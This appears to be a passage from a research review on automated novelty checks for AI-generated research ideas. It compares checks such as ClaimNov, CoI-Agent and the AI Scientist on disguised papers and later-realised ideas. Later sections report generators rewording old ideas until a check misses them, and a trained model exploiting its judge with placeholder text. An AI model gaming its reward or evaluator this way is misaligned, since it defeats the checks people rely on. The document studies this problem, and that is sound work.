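Liu and colleagues tested seven existing checks, and only CoI-Agent's caught nearly all the old ideas while rejecting few of the new ones. The other six either rejected a large share of the new ideas or caught few of the old ones. ClaimNov, Liu and colleagues' own claim-by-claim check, did about as well as CoI-Agent's. But the old ideas in this test were deliberate copies of published papers. In a small sample of AI-generated ideas that people judged had already been done, CoI-Agent's check and ClaimNov missed almost all of them.

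### Four sets of proposals

Each check received a proposal of 150 to 400 words and a fixed pool of papers to search instead of a live database. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the judge in every check that needed one. The researchers set a cutoff of March 2026, two months after the model's training data ends, so the model couldn't recognise later papers from memory.

The first set consists of disguised papers, which a check should reject. The researchers took 100 papers that the machine-learning conference ICML had chosen as spotlights in 2026 and that first appeared on arXiv after the cutoff. Sonnet 4.6 rewrote each one as a new proposal at four levels:

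1. "We did" becomes "we will", and the content stays close to the original.
2. The vocabulary and sentences change completely, though technical names may remain.
3. The proposal has a different motivation, presents the contributions in another order and doesn't use the method's original name.
4. The proposal starts from a different theoretical or practical problem and replaces specific numbers with general statements, so that a hurried reader would take it for unrelated work.

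At the two hardest levels, the model also had to confirm that the core contribution had not changed. Each pool contained the original paper and up to 19 similar papers from before the cutoff. Five originals had no usable neighbours, which left 95 papers and 380 disguises. The researchers also ran every disguise with the original removed from the pool, which made the same text a new idea relative to that pool.

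Another 400 proposals are "later-realised" ideas, which a check should pass. Sonnet 4.6 wrote 100 ideas from each of 30 highly cited NeurIPS 2025 papers. Claude Opus 4.6 divided each idea into contributions and compared them with the eight closest papers in the pool and the eight closest from after the cutoff. An idea qualified if later papers had established at least one of its contributions and the pool had established none. The name slightly overstates what happened, because researchers may have realised only one of an idea's several contributions. The pools for these ideas are larger, with up to 400 papers.

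The remaining proposals are only partly old. The researchers made 160 of them by rewriting papers submitted to ICLR in 2022 or 2023. In each case, a reviewer had objected that a particular earlier paper already contained one of the submission's contributions, and the researchers put that earlier paper in the pool. They also made 100 hybrids by having Sonnet 4.6 insert the main contribution of a paper from the pool into a later-realised idea.

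### Results on whole ideas

The table shows results for disguised papers and later-realised ideas. For *J*, the false-rejection rate is the share of later-realised ideas that the check rejected.

| Check | Disguised papers caught (of 380) | Disguises rejected with the original removed (of 380) | Later-realised ideas rejected | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist (2024) | 380 | 91 | 51.8% | 0.48 |
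| AI Scientist-v2, with a verdict added | 362 | 117 | 39.2% | 0.56 |
| Filter of Si and colleagues | 380 | 359 | 96.0% | 0.04 |
| CoI-Agent | 368 | 31 | 3.8% | 0.93 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 85 | 0 | 0% | 0.22 |
| ResearchAgent | 338 | 260 | 98.5% | −0.10 |
| Check modelled on OpenNovelty | 379 | 38 | 11.5% | 0.88 |
| ClaimNov | 367 | 18 | 1.5% | 0.95 |

The middle column shows whether a check rejected a disguise because it found the original. The filter of Si and colleagues rejected all 380 disguises, but it still rejected 359 of them after the original was removed, so only 21 of its verdicts depended on the one paper that contained the idea. The AI Scientist's check did much better, changing its verdict in 289 cases. But it named the original in only 292 of its 380 correct rejections, even though it could name up to three papers each time, so some of those rejections were probably based on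 the wrong paper.

AutoResearchClaw, which compares keywords, caught 90 out of 100 disguised copies at the lightest level of disguise and none at the other three levels. ResearchAgent caught 77% at the lightest level and over 90% at the others. A check that recognised copies should find the lightest disguises easiest, so ResearchAgent's scores probably reflected how original the proposals sounded. Part of its poor result comes from the pass mark of 4 out of 5, which Liu and colleagues had to choose because the system doesn't have one.

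The AI Scientist's false-rejection rate was 24% on disguises without their originals but 52% on later-realised ideas. The later-realised ideas had larger pools and were probably less original than ICML spotlight papers. A check's false-rejection rate on one kind of idea and pool may therefore be very different on another.

### One filter, two very different rejection rates

Si and colleagues' filter rejected 96% of the ideas that were later realised in this test, but at most about 1% of proposals in its original use.

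One likely reason is that the judge changed from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) in the original system to Sonnet 4.6 in the test. The newer model may detect more overlap between an idea and a paper, or apply a looser standard for what counts as the same approach.

The candidate papers were also much closer to the ideas. The original system used keyword searches of Semantic Scholar to find papers to compare with proposals on broad topics, such as new prompting methods to improve factual accuracy. For the later-realised ideas, the candidates came from the references and early citations of the paper that inspired each idea. Almost every candidate therefore addressed a similar problem, and the judge had to separate them by approach alone.

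These two explanations are hard to tell apart because the judge and the candidate papers changed at the same time. The high rejection rate for disguises without their originals doesn't help separate them, since those pools also consisted of close neighbours. Running both judges on both kinds of candidate papers would show how much each factor matters, but nobody seems to have published such a test.

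Removing only 1% of ideas was almost certainly too lenient, because Gupta and Pruthi confirmed copying in 24% of 50 AI-written documents, most of them from the same idea generator. A filter that rejects 96% of new ideas is also of little use. Anyone who adopts a published check with a newer model or another database should first test it on ideas whose novelty they already know.

### The AI Scientist's check with two judges

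The AI Scientist's check also behaves differently depending on the model used as judge. With GPT-4o it accepted micro-batching as novel, and with Sonnet 4.6 it rejected half of the ideas that were later realised. Those tests used different ideas, but Sternlicht and colleagues ran the check with two judges on the same ICLR 2026 submissions, 154 that reviewers had praised as original and 145 that they had criticised as unoriginal. The check could search Semantic Scholar.

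The rejection rates in this table follow from the reported F1 scores. The last two rows show results for a simple prompt that asks the model for a verdict without any search.

| Check | Judge | Unoriginal papers rejected | Original papers rejected | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist | Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 9% | 0.34 |
| AI Scientist | GPT-5.4 | 94% | 82% | 0.12 |
| Idea Novelty Checker | Claude Opus 4.6 | 28% | 7% | 0.20 |
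| Idea Novelty Checker | GPT-5.4 | 22% | 6% | 0.16 |
| Simple prompt | Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 17% | 0.61 |
| Simple prompt | GPT-5.4 | 93% | 55% | 0.38 |

The AI Scientist's check passed most papers with old ideas and most with new ones when it used Claude Opus 4.6, but rejected most of both when it used GPT-5.4. The Idea Novelty Checker was more consistent, perhaps because its prompt defines novelty and includes labelled examples.

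The low catch rates aren't necessarily failures. Reviewers may call a paper unoriginal because it makes only a small advance, and a check that looks for an existing copy of an idea should let such a paper through. The simple prompt uses the reviewers' sense of originality, which gives it an advantage here.

### How ClaimNov works

ClaimNov rates how fully earlier work covers each claim in an idea, then leaves the verdict to a stronger model. The final version has four steps:

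1. **Extraction.** GPT-4o mini lists the claims in the proposal and in every paper in the pool, and labels each as a problem, method, result or resource.
2. **Retrieval.** For each claim, an embedding search finds the closest claims of the same type, with at most one from each paper. It returns ten in a small pool and up to 40 in a large one.
3. **Rating.** GPT-4o mini rates each match from 1 to 5. A 2 means that the claims only share a topic, 3 means partial coverage, and 4 means that only minor details are missing.
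4. **Verdict.** Sonnet 4.6 reads the claims, their closest matches, the ratings and up to eight abstracts. It then decides whether one paper already does substantially the same thing, with the same core problem and the same core approach.

The disguised paper mentioned earlier, which scored 0.52 for novelty, shows how the coverage formula combines these ratings. Liu and colleagues had disguised it at the hardest level. The original paper was about making reinforcement learning more stable by limiting how much a model's behaviour varies from one update to the next. For one of the proposal's two method claims, the original paper's rating was 4 and the next two papers each had a 3. Suppose the other seven ratings were one 3 and six 2s. On the formula's scale from 0 to 1, a 4 becomes 0.75, a 3 becomes 0.5 and a 2 becomes 0.25, so

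coverage = (0.75 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.5 + …) / (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …) = 1.218 / 1.998 ≈ 0.61

and the claim's novelty is 1 − 0.61 = 0.39, the same as the published value.

The proposal also had a second method claim with a novelty of 0.39, a result claim with 0.38 and a problem claim with 0.75. The weighted average, which is the proposal's overall novelty, is

(0.2 × 0.39 + 0.2 × 0.39 + 0.3 × 0.38 + 0.4 × 0.75) / 1.1 ≈ 0.52

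More than half of this total comes from the problem claim, which was only a plan to test the method on language-model reasoning and robot control. The extraction step mislabelled this plan as a research problem and so gave it the largest weight.

The mistake did no harm because the final judge's prompt contains the ratings but not the overall score. The judge rejected the proposal, named the original paper and identified three of the four claims as already established. When the original paper was missing from the pool, the judge passed the same proposal.

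### What the claim ratings add

ClaimNov caught 367 of the 380 disguised papers and named the right original for 366 of them. It rejected six of the 400 later-realised ideas (1.5%). The researchers had used some of the test items during development, but the results were similar without them, with 96.5% of disguised papers caught and 0.7% of later-realised ideas rejected.

To test whether the claim ratings helped, they gave the same judge only the eight nearest abstracts. It caught slightly more disguises (373) but rejected 11.8% of the later-realised ideas. They also tried rejecting a proposal whenever a single earlier paper established one of its central claims. This caught all 380 disguises but rejected 56.8% of the later-realised ideas, so the ratings help only if the judge still considers the idea as a whole.

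The benefit was less clear with other judges. The table shows results for two open models on the later-realised ideas and a subset of 347 disguises.

| Judge | What it reads | Disguises caught (of 347) | Later-realised ideas rejected (of 400) | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | Abstracts | 319 | 25 | 0.86 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Claims and ratings | 287 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Abstracts | 343 | 104 | 0.73 |
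| Llama 4 Maverick | Claims and ratings | 304 | 26 | 0.81 |

The claim ratings made both models reject fewer ideas. This raised *J* for Llama 4 Maverick, which had been rejecting too many new ideas, but slightly lowered it for gpt-oss-120b, which hadn't.

ClaimNov's lead over CoI-Agent on whole ideas (*J* = 0.95 versus 0.93) is too small to be reliable. The 95% confidence interval for the difference, adjusted because many test ideas share a source paper, runs from −0.04 to 0.11. Of CoI-Agent's 15 false rejections, 14 involved ideas from a single NeurIPS paper, so its 3.8% false-rejection rate might have been under 1% with a different selection of papers, or much higher with more papers like that one.

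CoI-Agent's success is a little surprising, because its prompt limits the judge to reporting papers that can be considered identical to the idea. But that standard suits this test well, since a disguised paper is the same work as its original.

ClaimNov's final verdict costs about one cent per proposal, compared with four cents for CoI-Agent's check, but the one-cent figure excludes the ratings. A typical proposal has two or three claims, each with about 35 matches when the pool is large, so GPT-4o mini has to make roughly 90 comparisons.

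### Ideas that are only partly old

A useful check should pass an idea with one old part and, ideally, identify that part. The table shows the results of five checks on the disputed papers that ICLR accepted and on the hybrids.

| Check | Accepted papers rejected (of 62) | Hybrids passed (of 100) | Hybrids passed with the inserted paper named |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist (2024) | 53% | 18 | 0 |
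| Filter of Si and colleagues | 81% | 0 | 0 |
| CoI-Agent | 10% | 76 | 0 |
| Check modelled on OpenNovelty | 8% | 83 | 64 |
| ClaimNov | 3% | 91 | 18 |

ClaimNov kept more of the partly new ideas than the other four checks, and its lead over CoI-Agent is statistically significant. CoI-Agent and the two older checks identify an earlier paper only when they reject an idea, so a researcher can't use them to learn that an idea is worth pursuing but has one part that needs a citation.

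ClaimNov is designed to give this kind of advice, but it named the inserted paper in only 18 of the 91 hybrids it passed. A plain BM25 search using the whole proposal ranked the inserted paper first for 74 of the 100 hybrids. When ClaimNov's verdict was combined with that ranking, 67 hybrids passed with the inserted paper named, up from 18.

Part of the problem is extraction, because the later steps can't compare a contribution that the first step doesn't list. In 39 of the disputed papers, the reviewer's objection concerned a resource such as a dataset, but ClaimNov extracted a resource claim from only 12 of them. High ratings were rare but fairly reliable. Across all the hybrids, 15 papers were rated 4 or 5, and 13 of those were the inserted papers.

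The labels for the disputed papers are often wrong. Human annotators examined 100 of the objections and found that only 59 disputed the paper's novelty. The data also listed the wrong earlier paper in about a third of the cases. The overall pattern remains in a cleaner subset of 35 papers. ClaimNov rejected two of them, CoI-Agent five, the AI Scientist's check 14, and Si and colleagues' filter 28.

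### OpenNovelty's method for finished papers

*OpenNovelty* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a more thorough way to check individual contributions, designed to help reviewers of finished papers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 extracts a paper's main task and one to three contributions. For the task and each contribution, it writes a search query and two paraphrases of it in other academic vocabulary. This should help find reworded prior work, because an earlier paper may match a paraphrase even if it doesn't match the original query.

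In one example, the system ran 12 queries about training language-model agents and reduced the 2,328 results to 73 papers. For each contribution in a submission, the system selects up to ten papers. The model then compares the full text of each paper with the submission and classifies the paper as able to refute the claim to novelty, unable to refute it, or unclear.

To return a verdict of "can refute", the model must quote the relevant passages from both papers. Software then searches the texts for the quotations and changes the verdict to "cannot refute" if it can't find them. A reviewer can therefore inspect the evidence, and the system can find a method that an abstract doesn't mention.

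Even a genuine quotation may not support the verdict, so a person has to read it in context. The system also can't interpret figures or reliably compare formulas, so it may miss a method that an earlier paper expressed in different notation. Zhang and colleagues accept that their strict rule will miss some old contributions, because they consider a false accusation more harmful to an author. The developers of an AI scientist might reasonably prefer a rule that catches more old ideas but rejects some new ones, since they can easily replace a wrongly rejected idea.

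The check in the tables above is a simplified version of this method. It reads only abstracts, finds them with BM25 and judges all the contributions in one step. Its results therefore don't show how well the full OpenNovelty system works. Zhang and colleagues had run it on more than 500 ICLR submissions by January 2026, but they listed a comparison with expert judgements as future work.

### Were the later-realised ideas really new?

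The false-rejection rates depend on labels from Claude Opus 4.6, so Liu and colleagues had people check 45 of the 400 later-realised ideas. One annotator read each idea alongside the 20 most similar abstracts in its pool and decided whether any paper already did substantially the same thing. The annotators confirmed only 28 of the 45 ideas as new and judged the other 17 already done.

| Check | Rejected ideas that people judged new (of 28) | Rejected ideas that people judged already done (of 17) |
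|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist (2024) | 11 | 11 |
| Filter of Si and colleagues | 24 | 17 |
| CoI-Agent | 0 | 2 |
| Check modelled on OpenNovelty | 8 | 2 |
| ClaimNov | 2 | 0 |

None of the checks separated old ideas from new ones well. CoI-Agent and ClaimNov rarely rejected either kind. The AI Scientist's check, which looked much worse in the main test, caught 11 of the 17 old ideas but also rejected 11 of the 28 new ones.

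These don't estimate each check's error rate, because the sample deliberately included ten ideas that one of the more lenient checks had rejected and ten that another method had labelled old. After adjusting for this, the researchers estimate that about 60% of the 400 ideas were new, which leaves roughly 160 old ones. ClaimNov rejected only six ideas, so even if all six were old, it caught less than 4% of the old ones. CoI-Agent rejected 15, so it caught at most about 9%.

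The annotators may have been too strict. Even experts find it difficult to decide whether two ideas are substantially the same, and nobody gave a second opinion on these cases. When GPT-5 labelled the same ideas, it called 305 of the 400 new. On those 305, the AI Scientist's false-rejection rate fell to 43%, while the rate for the filter of Si and colleagues stayed at 95%. The AI Scientist's rate in the main test was therefore probably too high, but the filter of Si and colleagues rejects nearly all new ideas under either set of labels.

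A separate group of generated ideas is closer to what a check has to catch in practice, because nobody had disguised them on purpose. Opus 4.6 had matched each idea to a paper in the pool that seemed to do the same thing. People examined 15 of them and agreed that nine had already been done. A version of ClaimNov that always retrieved ten matches rejected one of the nine. The same judge, given only abstracts, rejected seven, but it also rejected three of the six ideas that people considered new.

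One out of nine is a catch rate of 11%, with a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to 48%. This estimate is very uncertain, but the whole interval is far below ClaimNov's 97% on disguised papers. In a larger group of 407 matched ideas, which people didn't verify, ClaimNov rejected 18% and the judge with abstracts rejected 55%.

Suppose 300 out of 1,000 generated ideas are old and the check wrongly rejects 1.5% of the new ones. If it catches 97% of the old ones, about 1% of the ideas that pass would be old. If it catches only 11%, 28% would be, barely less than the 30% before the check.

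An AI-generated idea, unlike a disguised paper, may share its central method with an earlier paper but add a new dataset, application or evaluation plan. ClaimNov can then rate several of the idea's claims as only partly covered by earlier work and label the idea new, even though a person may consider the additions unimportant.

### Texts and verdicts from the same model

Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the disguises, the generated ideas and the hybrids, and it also gave the verdicts. Language models tend to rate their own writing higher, so it may have judged these texts differently from proposals by a person or another model. gpt-oss-120b and Llama 4 Maverick could still separate disguises from later-realised ideas, which suggests that the main findings don't depend entirely on Claude judging its own writing. But every judge read texts written by Claude, so it's unclear from this test whether the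 checks work as well on human proposals.

A check's strictness may depend on which company's servers run the model. When the researchers sent the abstracts-only prompts for 150 ideas to Sonnet 4.6 through Amazon's service instead of Anthropic's, false rejections rose from 13 to 27. ClaimNov's verdicts were more stable. When the researchers repeated its run, three or four of the 474 verdicts changed.

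### Larger pools and open search

A pool of 20 papers makes the original easy to find. To see how much the small pool helped, Liu and colleagues enlarged the pools for 40 of the source papers to about 200 papers each. The table shows how many of the 40 disguises at each level the checks still caught.

| Level of disguise | ClaimNov, 20 papers | ClaimNov, about 200 papers | CoI-Agent, about 200 papers |
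|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lightest) | 40 | 40 | Not tested |
| 2 | 40 | 38 | Not tested |
| 3 | 39 | 35 | 35 |
| 4 (hardest) | 35 | 28 | 35 |

On the hardest disguises, ClaimNov's catches fell from 35 to 28 in the larger pools, where CoI-Agent caught 35. But CoI-Agent also rejected eight of these disguises when the original was missing, while ClaimNov rejected one. Subtracting these rejections leaves 27 for each, so neither has an advantage at this level.

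Even 200 papers is a tiny fraction of Semantic Scholar, so the checks' catch rates in an open search could be much lower.

Sternlicht and colleagues did test an open search, though for a different task. They let GPT-5.6 Sol search arXiv without limit before judging whether an idea was novel. The ideas were a mix of ICLR papers that reviewers had praised as original and simple AI-generated proposals, which the researchers assumed were less novel. GPT-5.6 Sol cost about ten times as much as Claude Opus 4.6 with five retrieved abstracts, and its macro-F1 was lower, at 78% compared with 89%. The test had no planted originals, so it can't show how often the model would have found a paper that already contained the idea.

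## What happens when ideas are rewritten until they pass?

When an idea fails the novelty check, some systems return it to the generator, usually with the paper that matched it, and the generator rewrites the idea. This repeats until a version passes or the system runs out of attempts. The version that passes may be a different idea, or the same idea reworded so that the check no longer finds the matching paper. A check that often misses reworded prior work will let both through.

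### SciMON's loop

SciMON is an early example of such a loop. Wang, Downey and colleagues (2024), in *SCIMON*, gave GPT-4 a research problem and a term to focus on, and asked for an idea of about a sentence. The system then revised the idea as follows:

1. An embedding search finds the 20 most similar ideas in a collection of language-processing papers from before 2021.
2. The system picks out any whose cosine similarity to the new idea is above 0.6.
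3. GPT-4 receives these and tries again, with instructions to make its idea "significantly different from the existing research".
4. The loop stops when all 20 similarities are below 0.6.

The test problems came from papers published in 2022, so the loop couldn't detect an idea that had first appeared in 2021.

Five annotators compared the drafts for 70 problems. In the best-performing version of the system, 88.9% of the rewritten ideas differed substantially from the originals, but only 55.6% were more novel, so about a third changed a lot without becoming more novel. Of the ideas that were rewritten a second time, 57.8% became more novel still.

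These results are encouraging but limited. The annotators compared each idea with its previous draft, not with the literature, so an idea could improve without being new. The evaluation also didn't include ideas that GPT-4 rewrote without seeing the similar papers, so simply asking it to try again might have worked as well. The rewritten ideas were longer, with about 22 new terms per rewrite, which may have made them seem more original.

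In one published example, GPT-4 first proposed a model that predicts pauses to find the boundaries between units of speech for live translation. In the first rewrite, it combined acoustic and linguistic features and wrote that the idea "differs from the existing research". In the second, it added an attention mechanism and reinforcement learning, and named the result "Adaptive Speech Unit Boundary Detection". Wang, Downey and colleagues acknowledge that such ideas are often superficial recombinations of common concepts. Many rewrites added the same few elements, such as adaptive models, graphs and the fusion of several data sources.

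Additions like these can lower the similarity score even if the old idea is still there. Suppose the first draft has the same embedding as an earlier paper, and the additions are unrelated to that paper. If *r* is the size of the additions relative to the original idea in the embedding, the similarity becomes

1 / √(1 + *r*²)

This falls to 0.71 when *r* is 1 and to 0.6 when *r* is 1.33. Real embeddings don't add this neatly, but an old idea with enough decoration can pass a threshold while keeping all of its original content.

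### Starting again or replacing one part

After a rejection, CoI-Agent generates a new idea instead of revising the old one, which gives the model more freedom than SciMON's loop does. But CoI-Agent's check rejects only near-identical ideas, so a modest change may be enough to pass.

The human evaluation in *Chain of Ideas* tested whole systems, so it doesn't show how much this loop helps. Ten researchers compared ideas from several systems on 50 topics, and CoI-Agent finished 56 Elo points ahead of the next-best automated system, which is equivalent to winning about 58% of comparisons between the two. That lead could have come from the chains of papers instead of the novelty check.

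*Scideator* (Radensky, Shahid and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that changes ideas in a more controlled way. It builds each idea from a purpose, a mechanism and an evaluation, each taken from a paper or supplied by the user. If the tool or the user judges an idea not novel, a language model suggests three alternatives, each replacing a different one of these facets. The user can see exactly what has changed and decide whether it matters.

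Scideator uses the same loose definition of novelty as Shahid and colleagues, so an idea with an old method can pass after only its evaluation is replaced. We also don't know whether people find the suggestions useful, because Radensky and colleagues turned them off in their study with 22 computer-science researchers.

### A changed idea or a changed description

Suppose a check rejects the river idea because it finds "Stage estimation from roadside video using piers". The generator might respond in either of these ways:

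- **A changed idea.** The new version estimates how fast the river is flowing. Water piles up against the upstream side of a pillar, and a faster current makes a higher pile. A height of 20 centimetres corresponds to a speed of roughly two metres per second. The system measures something else and needs different calculations.
- **A changed description.** The new version proposes to "infer inundation severity from the occlusion profile of vertical infrastructure in mobility imagery". The system still finds a bridge pillar in a traffic-camera picture and measures how much of it shows above the water.

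The first version might also be old, but it needs a new search. The second is still the idea in the rejected paper. If the check writes its queries from the new wording, it will probably search for "occlusion profile" and "vertical infrastructure" and miss the paper about piers. It then returns "novel" for both versions.

The loop already has a record of which paper caused the rejection, so an easy way to reduce this problem is to keep that paper on the list of candidates and have the judge compare it with every later version of the idea. The judge may still miss the overlap, but the comparison will include the paper even if the search no longer finds it.

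Without this safeguard, repeated attempts favour the disguise. If a check catches an old idea with probability *c* each time, and the generator only changes the wording, the chance that some version passes within *n* attempts is

1 − *c*<sup>*n*</sup>

With the catch rate of 0.63 from the first section, an unoriginal idea has a 37% chance of passing in one attempt and an 84% chance of passing at least once in four. Even with a catch rate of 0.9, the chance after four attempts is 34%. These figures assume that the attempts are independent, which they aren't. A judge that recognises the idea once may recognise it again, which would lower the chance of passing, but the generator also learns from each rejection which similarities to avoid, which would raise it.

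Ideas that pass on a later attempt also deserve more suspicion. Suppose 300 of 1,000 ideas are old, and the same check wrongly rejects 10% of new ones. In the first round, it passes 111 old ideas and 630 new ones, so 15% of those that pass are old. It rejects the other 189 old ideas and 70 new ones. If the generator only rewords these 259 ideas and the check's error rates stay the same, another 70 old ideas and 63 new ones pass, so about 53% of the ideas that pass on the second attempt are old. Because the final verdict alone doesn't show this difference, a system should also record the number of attempts.

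Changing an idea's format can affect a judge even when the content stays the same. Sternlicht and colleagues converted abstracts into short plans with two fields, purpose and mechanism. On a mix of human and AI-generated ideas, this lowered GPT-5.4's macro-F1 from 70.5% to 62.4% but barely changed Claude Opus 4.6's. The conversion was not meant to deceive the judges, but repeatedly rewriting ideas until they pass can favor wording that does.

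### Small tests of the loop

Liu and colleagues ran a pilot with 40 ideas, 20 from each of two published papers. They tested ClaimNov and CoI-Agent's check on the same first drafts, with pools of about 180 papers. After a rejection, the generator received the reason and the matching paper and could try again up to three times.

ClaimNov rejected three of the 40 first drafts, and CoI-Agent's check rejected one. ClaimNov averaged 1.08 checks per idea and CoI-Agent averaged 1.03, so all four rejected ideas passed on their first rewrite. This could happen if the feedback worked very well, but also if the generator only had to change the wording.

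We can't tell from the pilot which of these happened. Only three ideas were changed under one check and only one under the other, too few to compare the results with unchecked ideas. Liu and colleagues left the question to future work, partly because someone would have to establish the novelty of every rewritten idea. The checks may also have rejected few ideas because they were lenient, since both missed most of the ordinary AI-generated ideas that people judged to have been done already.

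*Read, Grep, and Synthesize* (Choi and Song, 2026) reports a similar result from two small tests of a system that combines methods from different areas of machine learning. With a novelty loop added, 28 of 30 ideas passed the first time in one test and 26 of 30 in the other. The averages of 1.07 and 1.13 rounds imply that the other six passed on the second attempt.

A larger study, *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2026), tested a system that develops a proposal over several rounds, without a rejection step, using a map of concepts from the literature. To score each idea, the researchers converted it to an abstract of about 250 words, retrieved ten related papers, and had three language models rate how much of its method had already been applied to the same task. Across 40 topics, the system scored higher than a single prompt without literature. But when they compared it with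 a one-step proposal from the same literature, no difference in novelty remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

Average scores were higher with iteration, so it may still be useful. The novelty scores are also noisy. Their correlation with expert ratings was only 0.39, measured on ideas the researchers had used while developing the judge.

### Training a generator to score well

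A developer can also use the check to help set rewards in reinforcement learning, where a model writes several ideas and training makes the ones with higher rewards more likely. This training affects every idea the model writes afterward, so any habits it has learned for getting around the check can carry over to later ideas.

*Probing Scientific General Intelligence of LLMs with Scientist-Aligned Workflows* (2025) describes a reward of this kind. The training program retrieves four related works for each idea and calculates their average cosine similarity to it, *S*. The idea earns the novelty reward if

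10 × (1 − *S*) > 5

or in other words, if the average similarity is below 0.5. A separate reward encourages the right output format.

This formula can reward an exact copy. If an idea has a similarity of 1 to one retrieved paper and 0.3 to the other three, the average is 0.475 and the idea gets the full reward. The model can also get the full reward by drifting off topic or adding unusual terms.

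Training raised the average novelty score of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 49.36 to 62.06. No experts assessed this gain, and the score may partly overlap with the training reward. According to *DeepInnovator* (2026), the same project's benchmark normally calculates novelty as the average of two numbers: how dissimilar an idea's embedding is to the literature, and how often a language model prefers the idea to a reference answer. If the reported scores used this method, half of each score measured almost the same thing as the reward, and a rise of about 25 points in dissimilarity alone would account for the whole gain.

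The only published before-and-after example is about predicting RNA's three-dimensional structure. The original answer combined two established techniques, while the trained model's answer was a "dual-branch transformer" with a "differentiable physics engine" and an uncertainty module. The second answer is more specific, but we can't tell whether it is more novel without a literature search. It also adds components, as SciMON tends to do.

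*EvoIdeator* (2026), which trains a generator with checklist-based feedback, also uses language models to evaluate its ideas. Its rewards prioritise scientific rigour, which sometimes makes the ideas less innovative.

In *Debate as Reward*, Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) took the opposite approach because they consider language models better at detecting similarity than novelty. They gave a model the research question behind a published paper and rewarded it for proposing the paper's main idea without seeing it. When experts compared ideas for 30 unsolved questions, they preferred this model's ideas to those of other systems on novelty, feasibility and effectiveness. The expert comparison independently supports the trained model, but it doesn't support rewarding distance from the literature.

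Salimi and colleagues also found that a generator can exploit a judge. In early training runs, the model sometimes wrote a placeholder such as "... the answer part ..." instead of an idea. The judge, which could see the published abstract, filled in the missing idea and rewarded the match. They tried more than fifty prompting strategies before settling on several models that debated each verdict. This final judge gave no false rewards on 177 examples labelled by experts, but they had used the same examples to choose between designs, so it probably makes some errors on new ones.

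No study appears to have had independent experts confirm that a retrieval-based novelty reward makes ideas newer. Liu and colleagues suggest using a claim-by-claim check as a reward, since it wouldn't penalise ordinary follow-up work. The check would still need to catch a much larger share of unoriginal AI-generated ideas, because training would reinforce the ones it missed.

### Do agents told to be novel explore more widely?

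A loop can also make a collection of ideas less varied if the generator keeps making the same kind of change. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, studied the variety of 219,655 ideas from 155 research areas. They generated the ideas in five ways, ranging from a single prompt to teams of agents, and tried each method with five language models. All the instructions included a request for novelty, and Agent Laboratory's required ideas to be "very innovative and unlike anything seen before".

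Each run started from five related papers. The table compares the resulting ideas with human papers.

| Measure | AI-generated ideas | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Average cosine distance between ideas in the same area | 0.554 | 0.599 |
| Average cosine distance from the five starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 |
| Share of the next year's most common keywords covered | 28.5% | 36.5% |

In the first row, the AI-generated ideas were more similar to each other than human papers were in 11 of 12 scientific fields, all but mathematics. In the other two rows, the human papers were later papers that cited at least one of the starting papers.

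Agent Laboratory's ideas moved furthest from the starting papers, with an average distance of 0.382, compared with 0.265 for a single prompt. But they were also the most similar to each other, with an average distance of 0.541 between ideas.

The comparison with later human papers is somewhat unfair to the agents. A later paper may cite one of the five starting papers for a minor detail and be about something else, which increases its distance from them. Cosine distance also mostly reflects topic, so an idea close to the starting papers could still be new. Because every system received some instruction to be novel, the study can't show what that instruction changed.

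### New compared with the supplied papers

An idea can differ from the papers in a prompt without being new to the wider literature. *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* measured both kinds of novelty in a study of 45,000 machine-learning ideas. Each prompt included either eight papers, chosen using one of five search strategies, or none. GPT-5.6 Luna then scored ideas from 1 to 5 against the supplied papers (local novelty) and against papers from a web search (global novelty).

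Choosing the most-cited relevant papers gave the highest local novelty, an average of 3.3, but global novelty varied little between strategies. When the researchers replaced 2025 models with their 2026 successors, local novelty rose for some model families and fell for another, while global novelty didn't change significantly for any of them. This is a concern for rewriting loops, which mainly reward local novelty because they direct the generator away from particular papers.

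There is less evidence on global novelty, because the researchers scored only one idea for each combination of model, topic and strategy. The judge was also less reliable for global novelty, where its scores on 20 ideas correlated at 0.50 with the average ratings of three PhD students, compared with 0.68 for local novelty. The scores could therefore have been too noisy to show real differences between strategies.

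The effects on variety were clearer. Ideas generated from the same eight papers were 5.6% to 17.9% less diverse than ideas generated without papers. When the researchers pooled ideas from different sets of papers, four of the five strategies produced 10.2% to 18.1% more diversity than using no papers. The fifth, based on CoI-Agent's chains, made almost no difference. Giving the generator a new set of papers after a rejection may therefore work better than asking for another rewrite based on the same ones, though the study didn't test this in a loop.
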